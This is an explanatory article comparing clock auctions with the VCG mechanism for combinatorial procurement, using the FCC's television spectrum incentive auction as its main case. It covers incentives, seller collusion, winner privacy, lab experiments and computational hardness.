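# Clock auctions versus VCG in combinatorial procurement: efficiency, cost and computation

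## What is being bought, and how is an auction for it judged?

Combinatorial procurement is buying from several sellers when only certain sets of purchases meet the buyer's need. For example, an agency building a highway needs every plot along one route or every plot along another, and half of each is useless. The owners know what their land is worth to them but the agency doesn't, so it has to get honest prices from the owners as well as find a workable set of plots.

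Two auction designs are serious candidates. In the VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, sellers submit sealed bids. The buyer takes the workable set with the lowest total bids and sets payments so that honest bidding is each seller's best strategy. In a clock auction, the buyer opens with high price offers and lowers them step by step, and a seller may leave as long as the buyer can still meet its needs without that seller. VCG requires an exact solution to a hard optimisation problem, while the clock auction requires only answers to many yes-or-no questions but may choose the wrong set.

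### The television auction

Much of the evidence about the two designs comes from one purchase. Between March 2016 and March 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the US airwaves, held an "incentive auction" to move part of the radio spectrum from broadcast television to wireless internet.

Mobile carriers could hardly have bought the stations out one at a time, because they need wide, unbroken blocks of spectrum. A carrier would have had to buy every station in a block, and each owner could have held out for most of the profit. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, explain how Congress weakened the owners' position in 2012. The law guaranteed each station interference-free coverage of its area on some channel, but not necessarily its current one. If a station on channel 45 refuses to sell,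 the FCC can move it to channel 30 and make room by buying out a station already there, so stations on different channels became competitors.

The FCC had to buy the rights of enough stations that the rest could fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. There were 2,990 US and Canadian stations before the auction, of which 175 were winners (Milgrom and Segal, *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, 2019). According to the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017), the winning stations' bids came to $10.05 billion and the carriers' bids for the cleared spectrum to $19.8 billion. At least $7.3 billion was left over to reduce the federal deficit. The purchase cleared channels 38 to 51, or 84 MHz. The FCC sold 70 MHz of this and left 14 MHz for unlicensed use.

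The FCC bought space in the band, and most of the 175 stations stayed on air. StreamTV Insider's *Broadcasters score $10B from FCC's spectrum auctions* reported that 30 would move to a lower channel and 133 would give up their licences but share a channel with another station. Only 12 planned to stop broadcasting over the air, according to Urgent Communications' *T-Mobile leads bidding in FCC's 600 MHz incentive auction*.

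The FCC bought broadcast rights from stations in a reverse auction and sold the cleared spectrum to carriers in a forward auction. Both used the same clearing target, the number of channels to free. The first target was 21 channels (126 MHz), which the reverse auction reached at a total price of $86.4 billion, but carriers offered $23.5 billion. The FCC lowered the target three times, resuming both auctions each time, until the carriers' offers covered the stations' prices and the FCC's expenses in January 2017.

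Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal all advised the FCC on the auction's design, so much of the published analysis comes from people with a stake in its success. However, anyone can check their theorems, and they have released the code of their feasibility checker.

### Values, feasible sets and honest bids

A seller's private value is the payment at which it would be indifferent between selling and keeping its property, and only the seller knows it. A single-minded seller has one item or bundle to sell and one such value for it, like the owner of a single station whose only choice is to sell it or keep operating it. Most of the theory assumes single-minded sellers. Some real sellers were not single-minded, because companies owned several stations and a station could also take a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band.

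A feasible set is a set of sellers whose combined property meets the buyer's need. In the television case, a set of stations is feasible if the FCC can find channels for every station outside the set. The FCC expressed the limits on interference as about 2.7 million rules of the form "station A cannot use channel X if station B uses channel Y", so testing a finished channel plan only requires checking it against each rule.

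Finding a plan is hard in general. The task is a version of colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour, with channels for colours. It is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is quick on all cases of such a problem, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, none exists. Many particular cases are easy, though, so a clock auction may still be practical. Picking the *cheapest* feasible set is harder still in practice, because the buyer must compare an enormous number of sets instead of testing one.

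A mechanism is truthful, or strategy-proof, if a seller can do no better than to bid its true value, whatever the other sellers bid.

### The VCG rule

Write $b_i$ for seller $i$'s bid and $\mathcal{F}$ for the collection of feasible sets. Under VCG the buyer chooses the feasible set $A^*$ with the lowest total bid:

$$A^* \in \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i \in A} b_i$$

Each winner then receives its threshold price, the highest bid at which it would still have won:

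$$p_i = \min_{A \in \mathcal{F},\, i \notin A} \sum_{j \in A} b_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in A^*,\, j \neq i} b_j$$

The first term is the cheapest way to manage without seller $i$. The second is what the other winners bid. If $i$ had asked for more than the difference, the buyer would have done better with the set that leaves it out. (If no feasible set leaves it out, the first term has no value and the buyer needs a ceiling price.)

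In a layout from Milgrom and Segal, three stations stand in a row, with one channel left for them. North and South are far enough apart to share it, but Centre interferes with both, so the regulator can buy either Centre or both North and South. Suppose the owners' values, in millions of dollars, are 3 for North, 4 for South and 10 for Centre. VCG buys North and South, whose total value is 7. If North were not for sale, the regulator would have to buy Centre at 10, so North receives 10 − 4 = 6. By the same reasoning, South receives 10 − 3 = 7, and the regulator pays 13 in total.

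North's own bid is not part of the sum that sets its price of 6. Bidding 5 instead of 3 changes nothing, and bidding 6.5 loses a sale that would have brought a profit of 3. Had North's true value been 8, a low bid would have won it a payment of 6 for something worth 8. The same reasoning applies to every seller and every set of rival bids, so VCG is truthful. It is the only truthful auction that always picks the set with the lowest total value and pays the losers nothing. Its drawback is the computation it requires, because the buyer must solve the optimisation once to choose the winners and once more for each winner to set its price.

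### Two yardsticks

An auction's value loss is the total value that the owners place on the items it buys. In the three-station example, VCG has a value loss of 7, the smallest possible. Procurement cost is the total paid to the winners, which is 13 here. The difference of 6 is the sellers' profit, which the buyer gives up because it doesn't know their values.

In the incentive auction, efficiency depended on payments as well as value loss. A payment by itself only transfers money, whereas taking a station off the air is a real loss to somebody. But the carriers had to cover the stations' prices, so a more expensive reverse auction meant fewer channels cleared, which Milgrom and Segal also count as a loss of efficiency.

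One auction can have a lower procurement cost but a higher value loss than another. If a different auction had ended with the regulator buying Centre for 11, as a clock auction with suitably weighted offers can, procurement cost would have fallen from 13 to 11, but value loss would have risen from 7 to 10.

The same thing can happen without three stations in a row. Consider a buyer who needs one of two items. Seller A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and seller B's anywhere between 5 and 15. To minimize the expected payment, the economist Roger Myerson's theory of optimal auctions has the buyer rank sellers by "virtual cost", which is the value plus a correction for how the seller's values are distributed. Here the virtual cost is twice the value for A, and twice the value minus 5 for B. If A's value is 6 and B's is 7, the virtual costs are 12 and 9, so the buyer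 takes B although A would have given up less. In return, the buyer pays A less when A wins. If B's value is 7, A wins only if its own value is below 4.5, and it receives 4.5 instead of 7.

The FCC did something similar by making lower offers to stations with fewer viewers. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, found in simulations that the FCC's pricing rule cut payments substantially but lost some efficiency. When one auction has both the lower value loss and the lower cost, the comparison is easy. Otherwise, someone has to decide how to weigh a dollar saved by the buyer against a dollar of value destroyed, and this literature has no formula for that.

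Why measure the value lost and not the value preserved? The two pick out the same best outcome, because the stations' total value is fixed and whatever the buyer doesn't take stays on air. They give very different impressions of everything short of the best. Suppose the stations are worth 100 in all, the optimum buys stations worth 2, and the auction buys stations worth 5. The auction preserves 95 out of a possible 98, or 97%, which sounds close to perfect. Yet it destroyed two and a half times as much value as it had to. The usual measure brings this out:

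$$\text{value loss ratio} = \frac{\text{value loss of the auction}}{\text{smallest possible value loss}} = \frac{5}{2} = 2.5$$

Newman and colleagues give a further reason to measure value loss rather than value preserved. If a station that is easy to fit in, perhaps because it interferes with nobody, became a hundred times more valuable, value preserved would rise sharply even though the auction had performed no better. Value loss would not change. With 175 winners among 2,990 stations, nearly any outcome would have scored well on value preserved. The value loss ratio exaggerates inefficiency when the smallest possible loss is close to zero, so it helps to know the underlying amounts too.

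Some papers report only the excess of the value loss ratio over 1, so a "5% efficiency loss" means a ratio of 1.05. A station that changes band loses only part of its value, so *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) counts each station's loss as its value in its old band minus its value in the new one, taking the new value as zero if the station goes off the air. Where nobody can compute the optimum, as at national scale, researchers compare the value losses of two auctions directly, because the unknown denominator is the same in both ratios and cancels.

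### Rising clocks and falling clocks

Clock prices rise when the auctioneer is selling and fall when it is buying. In a sale, such as the auction of a single painting, the price starts low, a bidder who refuses an increase leaves for good, and whoever remains at the end pays the last price accepted. In procurement, the offers start high and fall, and the sellers who remain receive the last price they accepted. A buyer's value is the most it will pay and a seller's is the least it will take, so the threshold price is the lowest bid that would still win in a sale and the highest that would still win in procurement. Milgrom and Segal develop their theory for falling prices and note that it carries over to sales "with obvious sign adjustments".

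That holds for the bidders' incentives, but the value an auction loses also depends on which bidders the constraint applies to. In the television purchase, the stations that left the auction had to fit into the remaining channels, whereas in many sales the winners have to fit. A bound on the lost value proved for one case needs a separate proof for the other.

A Dutch auction, used in flower markets, also has a falling price but is not an auction of this kind. The auctioneer is selling, and the first buyer to accept the current price wins and pays it. Buyers do better to wait until the price has dropped below their value, so the format isn't truthful.

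Readers are more likely to confuse this auction with the combinatorial clock auction, a format for selling spectrum licences. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of a Canadian spectrum auction, lists that format among those that are hard to model because they have many items and are strategically complex. The bidders in a combinatorial clock auction are buyers, who may want any of a large number of packages. They name a package at each set of rising prices, then submit sealed bids for packages, and the regulator solves an optimisation problem to find the winners. The clock auction that the FCC used to buy out television stations, which economists also call a deferred-acceptance auction, has no such final step. In its basic form, each seller offers one item and says yes or no to a price as it falls, and the buyer buys from the sellers who remain.

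## How does a clock auction choose and pay sellers using only feasibility checks?

In a clock auction, the buyer starts by provisionally buying from every participating seller, which is feasible but expensive. It then lowers its offers and releases sellers as they refuse. Before each release, a solver only has to check whether the buyer could still meet its need without that seller and those already released. Unlike VCG, the auction never adds up the bids in a set.

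### The steps

Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, describe a simplified version of the FCC's auction in which a station either sells or stays in its band. A single stage runs like this:

1. The buyer gives each seller $s$ a score $w_s$ and makes an opening offer of $w_s p_0$, where $p_0$ is the opening clock price (900 dollars in the FCC's case). The FCC gave higher scores to stations with more viewers and to stations that were harder to fit in. An owner who declines the opening offer takes no part and keeps its item.
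2. In each round $t$ the clock price falls by 5% of its current level or 1% of its opening level, whichever is larger: $p_t = p_{t-1} - \max(p_{t-1}/20,\; p_0/100)$.
3. The buyer goes through the active sellers one at a time. For each, the feasibility checker searches for a way to release that seller along with everyone already released. For television this means finding a channel for the station as well as for every station that has exited or never took part.
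4. If the checker finds no way, the seller freezes. Its price stays at the last offer it accepted.
5. If the checker finds a way, the seller gets the new offer, $w_s p_t$. It either accepts and stays active, or refuses and exits. An exit is final, and the seller keeps its item and receives nothing.
6. The auction stops when no active sellers remain. The buyer then buys from every frozen seller at the price at which it froze.

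With an opening price of $900, the clock price drops by $45 in the first round and $42.75 in the second. The cuts shrink until the price is near $180, after which each cut is $9. The price reaches zero in the 52nd round at the latest. With 5% cuts alone, it would never reach zero.

The check in step 3 is the NP-hard channel-assignment problem, and Milgrom and Segal put the number of checks in the FCC's auction at about 75,000. Nobody could expect the solver to answer all of them within the time limit. The FCC treated a time-out as "cannot be released", so the seller froze. This rule ensures that every station left on air has a channel, however badly the solver does, because the buyer can do without the sellers released at the start, and another seller is released only after the solver finds a plan that includes it. A time-out can still make the buyer pay for a station it didn't need.

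In practice the FCC collected all the answers for a round, then went through the stations one by one, running the check before reading each answer. If a station no longer fitted, the FCC ignored its answer and left its price unchanged. The order could matter a little. When two neighbouring stations refuse in the same round and only one of them fits, the one processed first exits and the other's price freezes at the previous round's level. An honest seller doesn't lose by this, because it accepted that price a round earlier.

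### Six stations and one channel

Newman and colleagues illustrate the auction with six stations, A to F, and one channel for those that stay on air. A interferes with B, and B with C. D, E and F all interfere with each other. Suppose the owners' values, in millions of dollars, are 60 for A, 50 for B, 40 for C, 30 for D, 20 for E and 10 for F. All scores are 1, so every active station faces the same offer, and the clock falls smoothly from 100.

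| Price | What happens | Staying on air | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All six accept | none yet | none |
| 60 | A exits, so B no longer fits | A | B at 60 |
| 40 | C exits | A, C | B at 60 |
| 30 | D exits, so E and F no longer fit | A, C, D | B at 60, E at 30, F at 30 |

The buyer gets B, E and F. It pays 120 for stations that are worth 80 to their owners.

The buyer stops lowering E's price even though E would have sold for 20, because the buyer doesn't know that. If it kept lowering the offer and E refused, E would be entitled to a channel and none would be available. The price therefore has to stop as soon as the buyer can't do without the seller. D, the last station that could have taken E's place among the sellers, sets what E earns.

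Each check in this example tests whether one station can share a channel with another, such as B with A. The auction never compares B, E and F as a group with any other group. The result still happens to be the best possible one, because A and C together are worth more than B, and D is worth more than E or F. If B were worth 70 instead of 50, the auction would choose the wrong stations. B would exit first, at 70, and A and C would both freeze. The buyer would take A and C, worth 100 together, to make room for B, when it could have bought B and lost only 70. This happens because B is the most valuable single station and no step weighs it against A and C combined.

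### Rejecting the worst bid first

This behaviour is typical of a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reverses it. Milgrom and Segal prove that clock auctions with honest bidders produce the same outcomes as greedy rejection algorithms.

The algorithm that matches the auction above starts with a sealed bid $v_s$ from every seller and computes a ranking number for each:

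$$r_s = \begin{cases} v_s / w_s & \text{if } s \text{ can still be released} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It rejects the bid with the highest number, recomputes the numbers and repeats until they are all zero. The remaining sellers win, and each receives its threshold price. An honest seller in the clock auction refuses as soon as $w_s p_t$ drops below $v_s$, which is when the clock price drops below $v_s / w_s$. So as the clock falls, the releasable seller with the highest ranking number exits next. The price at which a seller freezes is also its threshold price. For example, B froze at 60, and if it had refused any price below 61, it would have exited before A.

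If the score represents the space a seller takes up, this is George Dantzig's 1957 rule for packing a knapsack, which adds items in order of value per unit of space, highest first.

The general result covers auctions whose prices move in more complicated ways. The ranking number may be any function that never falls when the seller's own bid rises. It may depend on the bids of sellers already rejected, but not on those of other sellers still active. To turn an auction into an algorithm, Milgrom and Segal count the rounds seller $s$ would last, given the bids of the sellers already out, if nobody else ever left. They set the ranking number $r_s$ to 1 divided by that count, or to zero if $s$ would never leave, so the seller who would leave soonest has the highest ranking number.

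To turn an algorithm into an auction, the designer takes a finite list of possible values for each seller and starts each seller's price at the top of their list. In each round, the auction lowers the price of the seller whose current price gives the highest ranking number by one notch. If sellers tie, it lowers each of their prices. The first seller whose price drops below their value is the one the algorithm would have rejected.

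A buyer could instead collect sealed bids and have a computer simulate the clock. The winners and payments would be the same. Honest bidding would still be a dominant strategy, but no longer an obviously dominant one, and winners would have to reveal their costs, which the live clock lets them keep private.

An auction that greedily accepts the most attractive bids, instead of rejecting the least attractive, can also be truthful if winners receive threshold prices. But according to Milgrom and Segal, these auctions have no obviously strategy-proof version, and groups of sellers can manipulate them.

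### Why honest bidding is obviously dominant

VCG is truthful, but this may not be obvious to a seller. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the point where any deviation first departs from it, its worst outcome is at least as good as the deviation's best outcome. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

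A seller bids honestly in a clock auction by accepting every offer that is at least its value and exiting at the first offer below it. For a single-minded seller, the proof that honest bidding is obviously dominant has two cases. Let the seller's value be $v$ and its current offer be $p$.

Suppose $p \geq v$. An honest seller accepts, then either sells for at least $v$ or exits later and keeps its item, so its profit is at least zero. Its only deviation is to exit now, which gives zero profit.

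Suppose the offer is $p < v$. An honest seller exits and makes zero. The only alternative is to accept. Offers never rise, so any later sale would be at $p$ or less, which is a loss, and at best the seller exits later and makes zero.

In both cases the best result of deviating is no better than the worst result of honesty.

VCG fails the same test. In the three-station example, North values its station at 3. If it bids 3, its worst outcome is not selling, for a profit of zero. If it bids 5, it might sell for 6 and make a profit of 3. To see that bidding 5 is still a mistake, North has to work out that whenever a bid of 5 sells, a bid of 3 would have sold at the same price. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), the basic difference between the formats is that a bidder has to compare strategies case by case in a sealed second-price auction but not in a clock auction.

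The proof needs only that offers never rise and that a seller can leave whenever its offer falls. It doesn't depend on how the buyer decides whose price to lower or on how good the solver is. If the solver times out on a seller, that seller's price freezes at a level it has already accepted. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) makes the same point for sales, where honest bidding stays obviously dominant however the auctioneer chooses the prices.

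Sellers in a clock auction can also bid honestly without trusting the buyer. Under VCG, North never sees the rival bids that set its payment. A dishonest buyer who had read North's bid of 3 could report rival bids that bring North's payment down to 3, and an owner who feared this would bid more than its value. Suppose an organiser can make each participant only the promises that this participant could catch it breaking. Li proves that such an organiser can deliver exactly the outcomes that some obviously strategy-proof mechanism can deliver. Li mentions spectrum auctions as a case where this matters, because bidders would find it hard and costly to check the output of the auctioneer's software.

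A dishonest buyer could still hurt a seller in a clock auction. If the buyer in the six-station example secretly ignored the freeze and lowered B's price to 55, B would earn less than it should. But B would still do best by accepting any price above 50 and refusing any price below.

The word "obviously" does not quite fit the FCC's procedure, because the FCC collected answers before running the checks. A station could refuse an offer and then freeze at its previous, higher price, which is better than the worst outcome that could follow from accepting. Refusing had no influence on the check, so honesty was still dominant, but a seller needs a little case-by-case reasoning to see it.

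Clock auctions are nearly the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. For problems in which each participant either ends up in the deal or doesn't, Li finds that every such mechanism is in essence a "personal-clock auction", where each participant faces its own sequence of worsening prices. These include ascending sales, descending procurement auctions and some hybrids. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects the definition of a personal-clock auction for a corner case in which participants have more than one way of staying in.

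All of this assumes single-minded sellers. An owner of several stations can sometimes gain by withdrawing one to raise the price of another, and in the real auction, stations that could also bid to move to a lower band had no obviously dominant strategy.

### Sellers who act together

Under VCG, two winners can raise each other's payments by lowering their bids. In the three-station example (values of 3 for North, 4 for South and 10 for Centre), North's payment is Centre's bid minus South's bid, so every dollar South takes off its bid adds a dollar to North's payment and leaves South's payment unchanged. Each receives 9 if both bid 1, and 10 if both bid 0, in which case the buyer pays 20 instead of the 13 it would pay if both bid their values.

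Underbidding can also change who wins. Suppose North and South are each worth 6 to their owners, so the buyer should take Centre. If North and South both bid 0, they win and receive 10 each, making a profit of 4 each, even though both stations should have stayed on air.

In a clock auction on the original values, Centre has a score of 2 because it blocks two stations, and each of the others has a score of 1. Centre's offer is twice the clock price, so it exits when the clock reaches 5. The prices for North and South then freeze at 5 each. North and South cannot raise that price even by acting together, because Centre's exit determines it.

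Milgrom and Segal show that in every clock auction with single-minded sellers, no coalition can deviate from honest bidding in a way that makes all its members strictly better off. Until the first member departs from honesty, the buyer makes the same offers as it would to honest sellers. Because honesty is obviously dominant, the best outcome this member can get by deviating, whatever its partners do, is no better than the worst it could have got by staying honest. So that member doesn't gain.

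This property is called *weak* group strategy-proofness because a group can still deviate in a way that benefits some members and leaves the others no worse off. Centre, for example, is going to lose anyway. If it exits when its offer is 16 instead of waiting for 10, the clock stops at 8 and North and South receive 8 each, while Centre still gets nothing. All three would gain if North and South secretly paid Centre to exit early, but the theorem doesn't cover payments made outside the auction.

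### What the winners reveal

In a clock auction, the buyer learns very little about the winners' values. In the six-station example, it learns that B's value is at most 60 and that E's and F's are at most 30. It learns the values of A, C and D almost exactly, because those stations exited.

Unconditional winner privacy, as Milgrom and Segal define it, requires that if a seller would win with either of two values against the same rivals, the auction runs identically in both cases. The other participants then couldn't tell which value the seller had, even if they pooled everything they had seen. A clock auction with honest bidders satisfies this because a winner never exits, and so gives the same answers in both cases. Conversely, Milgrom and Segal prove that if any procedure with suitable incentives can choose winners by some rule while protecting them in this way, a clock auction can carry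 out the same rule.

VCG can't offer this because calculating its payments requires the winners' exact values. Anyone who knows North's payment and Centre's bid can find South's value by subtraction.

Milgrom and Segal see several practical benefits. Owners may worry less about misuse of what they disclose. An owner who finds it hard to work out an exact value only has to know whether the current offer is enough. A public agency can avoid publishing the size of each winner's windfall, which can be politically awkward.

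The FCC's auction gives some idea of how much about sellers' values stays hidden. Newman and colleagues used the bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction, to estimate what UHF stations were worth to their owners, but they could derive only upper and lower bounds. For some stations the bounds were a single clock step apart. For most the gap was wider, and in some cases the bids added nothing to what one could have assumed without them.

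### A buyer with a limited budget

A clock auction can keep the buyer within a fixed budget by running for longer. If the frozen prices add up to more than the budget, the buyer resumes lowering them until the total fits. In the three-station example with scores of 1, 2 and 1, the prices for North and South froze at 5 each, for a total of 10. With a budget of 9, the buyer lowers both prices to 4.5, and both owners still accept. With a budget of 7, the prices have to fall to 3.5, South refuses, and the buyer cancels.

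Freezing protects the buyer from losing a seller it needs. A buyer who would rather cancel than overspend gives up that protection. The extended procedure is also a clock auction, so honest bidding remains obviously dominant. The extension changes nothing when the original prices fit the budget. The FCC cut its clearing target for the same purpose, with cancellation as the last resort.

VCG is no longer truthful if the buyer has a budget and cancels the sale when payments exceed it. Suppose the buyer of the same three stations has a budget of 12. Honest bids lead to payments of 13, so the buyer cancels and nobody earns anything. If North bids 4.5 instead of its true value of 3, it still wins and is still paid 6, but South's payment falls from 7 to 5.5. The total is then 11.5, so the sale goes ahead and North makes a profit of 3.

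### Do people bid honestly in practice?

A 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that people bid closer to their values in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction, though in theory the two should give the same result. That study had two groups of bidders for each format, and Li repeated the comparison with 18 groups of four people for each. Each auction sold a single money prize, and the price rose in the clock auctions. Each bidder's value was the sum of an amount common to the group, between $10 and $110, and a private amount between $0 and $20, and bidders knew only the sum.

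After ten rounds, each group played ten more in an unfamiliar format, where the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random mark-up of up to $3 that nobody knew in advance. The new format guarded against the possibility that people did better in the clock auction only because they had seen one before. The table gives the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In the standard auctions, this gap is the error in the closing price.

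| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Random mark-up | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Random mark-up | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

Errors under sealed bids were larger than the profit of about $4 that the winner of a standard auction could expect with honest bidding. The errors shrank with practice in the standard sealed-bid auction but remained well above those in the clock auction.

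Li also tested obvious strategy-proofness without an auction, by having four people divide four cash prizes in order of priority. When each person submitted a ranked list in advance, 36% of games ended differently from how they would have with correct play. When people simply picked a prize on their turn, 7% did. Picking the largest remaining prize requires no auction theory, and submitting a list is equally easy in principle, but people had much more trouble with the list.

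Zhang (2026) reviews the evidence in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* and doubts that obviousness is the reason for the clock's advantage. The most informative experiment replicates Li's auctions with extra treatments. In one of these, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise and carry out their bids for them. This "passive clock" is still a sealed-bid auction, so honest bidding isn't obviously dominant in it, yet it removed about half of the difference between sealed bids and the full clock auction. Letting people bid live, which makes honest bidding obviously dominant, removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. The remaining almost 40% came from letting bidders see their rivals drop out, which in theory should make no difference.

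According to Zhang, a clock draws attention to an easy comparison. At each price the bidder chooses between leaving now and staying one step longer, and the choice matters only if the last rival leaves at exactly that price. Zhang acknowledges that the passive clock might also work simply because people learn from watching their own bids play out. Under either explanation a clock helps, but the feature that helps most may not be the one in Li's theorem.

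The gain from the passive clock came about one round later than with the live clock, because people had to bid once before they saw it. This has some bearing on a purchase like the FCC's, where a television owner who sells a station only once gets no practice rounds. The live clock therefore keeps an advantage there that disappears in a long laboratory session.

Several other results in Zhang's review fit with a real but limited advantage for clock auctions. Changing the payoffs from mistaken bids alters behaviour sharply in sealed-bid auctions but hardly at all in clock auctions, which suggests that bidders in clock auctions aren't weighing those payoffs. An experiment by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas found that describing the sealed-bid rules so that it was clearer that truthful bidding is the best strategy made no difference to bidding. But when Kagel and Levin compared auctions of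 several identical units, the clock format did best only when bidders could see rivals drop out, and otherwise wasn't clearly better than sealed bids.

Almost all these experiments sell one item, or a few identical ones, to bidders whose values the experimenter has assigned. None includes the interference constraints of the television auction. Real sellers also have to work out their own values, and the auction format could affect the values they arrive at. *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices* (Ehrhart and Ott, 2019) compares a sealed-bid procurement auction with three descending clock auctions. It assumes that people want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. If so, a seller's value may not be the single fixed number that the proof of obvious dominance assumes.

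A clock auction also gives sellers many chances to make mistakes. A station in the FCC's auction, for example, could face dozens of offers. Zhang describes a rationing experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez in which participants decided step by step whether to stop or let their allocation move by one more unit. Individual choices were more often consistent with the dominant strategy under this obviously strategy-proof procedure, but it produced the intended outcome no more often than asking everyone directly. The experimenters attributed this to mistakes that added up over several moves.

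## What does exact VCG cost to compute, and why not approximate it?

In a VCG auction each seller bids once, and the rest is computation. Newman and colleagues formulated this computation for the television purchase as an integer program, an optimisation whose variables must be whole numbers. They considered only the UHF band, so each station either stays on air there or sells.

### The integer program

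For each station $s$ and each channel $c$ it may use, the variable $x_{s,c}$ equals 1 if the station gets that channel and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the stations taking part in the auction and $N$ the stations that are not, which must stay on air. Let $D(s)$ be the channels open to station $s$, $I$ the list of forbidden combinations and $b_s$ the station's bid. The program is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s \in P}\sum_{c \in D(s)} b_s\, x_{s,c} \\
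\text{subject to}\quad & x_{s,c} + x_{s',c'} \le 1 && \text{for every forbidden pair } \{(s,c),(s',c')\} \in I \\
& \sum_{c \in D(s)} x_{s,c} \le 1 && \text{for every } s \in P \\
& \sum_{c \in D(s)} x_{s,c} = 1 && \text{for every } s \in N \\
& x_{s,c} \in \{0,1\} && \text{for every } s \text{ and } c \in D(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution minimises the value loss by keeping as much value on air as possible. No two stations interfere, each participating station gets at most one channel, and every station outside the auction gets exactly one. The FCC would buy the participating stations that get no channel.

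In the three-station example (values of 3 for North, 4 for South and 10 for Centre, with one channel), the program maximises $3x_N + 4x_S + 10x_C$ subject to $x_N + x_C \le 1$ and $x_S + x_C \le 1$. The best solution keeps Centre on air, for a value of 10, because North and South together are worth only 7.

To price a winner, the buyer moves it from $P$ to $N$, which forces it to stay on air, and solves the program again. The winner's price is the resulting drop in the value that the other stations keep on air. With North on air, Centre must go off air and South can stay, so the others' value falls from 10 to 4 and North receives 6.

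With 175 winners, as in the FCC's auction, VCG would need 176 optimisations, one for the allocation and one for each winner's price. The 175 pricing optimisations can run in parallel, but only after the allocation is solved, and each is about as large as the allocation problem.

Solvers usually start by allowing fractional values, which makes the problem easy but the answer too optimistic. Suppose three stations worth 20 each all interfere with one another and there is one channel. The fractional solution gives each station half the channel, for an upper bound of 30, but the best real plan is worth 20. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, fixing a variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and computes an upper bound for each. It can stop when no branch could beat the best plan found so far. A good plan may turn up early, but proving that nothing better exists can take far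 longer. Newman and colleagues had no VCG allocation for the 1,399 US stations in their national model after several days of computing.

### Why 75,000 checks are easier than 176 optimisations

The FCC's clock auction needed about 75,000 feasibility checks, which had to run one after another because each depended on which bidders had already exited. According to *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, only minutes were available for each check. Judged only by the number of problems to solve, VCG appears to need less computation.

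The case of a single channel shows why it isn't. A computer can check whether a set of stations can share one channel by looking at each pair, but finding the most valuable set that can share it is NP-hard. This is a version of the clique problem, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying all the groups.

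With many channels the checks are NP-hard too, but *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* gives several reasons to expect a solver to do well on those that arise in practice. The stations and their interference constraints are known in advance, so engineers can tune the solver to them. The solver only has to handle sets of stations that arise when stations exit in a plausible order, not the worst possible sets. Each check adds one station to a set that already has a working channel plan, which the solver can use as a starting point. Usually the new station fits without any other station changing channels.

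A VCG solver could also use the fixed map and start each pricing problem from a plan it already has, but it would still have to prove that no better plan exists. A clock auction doesn't need such a proof, because it treats a time-out as a "no". Proving a "no" quickly saves time, but the auction would run correctly even if its solver could only find plans.

Some procurement problems are small enough or simple enough for exact optimisation, so none of this rules out VCG everywhere.

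### What NP-hardness rules out

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of the television optimisation or the feasibility check. Whether P = NP was still an open question in December 2026.

Older papers often make a stronger claim. Milgrom and Segal, for example, say that NP-hardness means roughly that worst-case computing time grows exponentially, assuming P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP would still allow running times between polynomial and exponential, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. The exponential claim needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis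 is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time in the worst case.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which one of the company's models found independently.

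This does not by itself make large VCG auctions practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The formula for fitting all the television stations into one reduced set of channels had 73,187 variables and about 2.9 million clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven search, the method used by today's practical SAT solvers and by one of the two solvers in the FCC's checker.

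### Small errors in the totals, large errors in the prices

If the buyer can't compute the exact optimum, it could stop the solver early and accept a nearly optimal plan. This might be acceptable for the allocation, but it can make the prices badly wrong, because a VCG price is a small difference between two very large totals.

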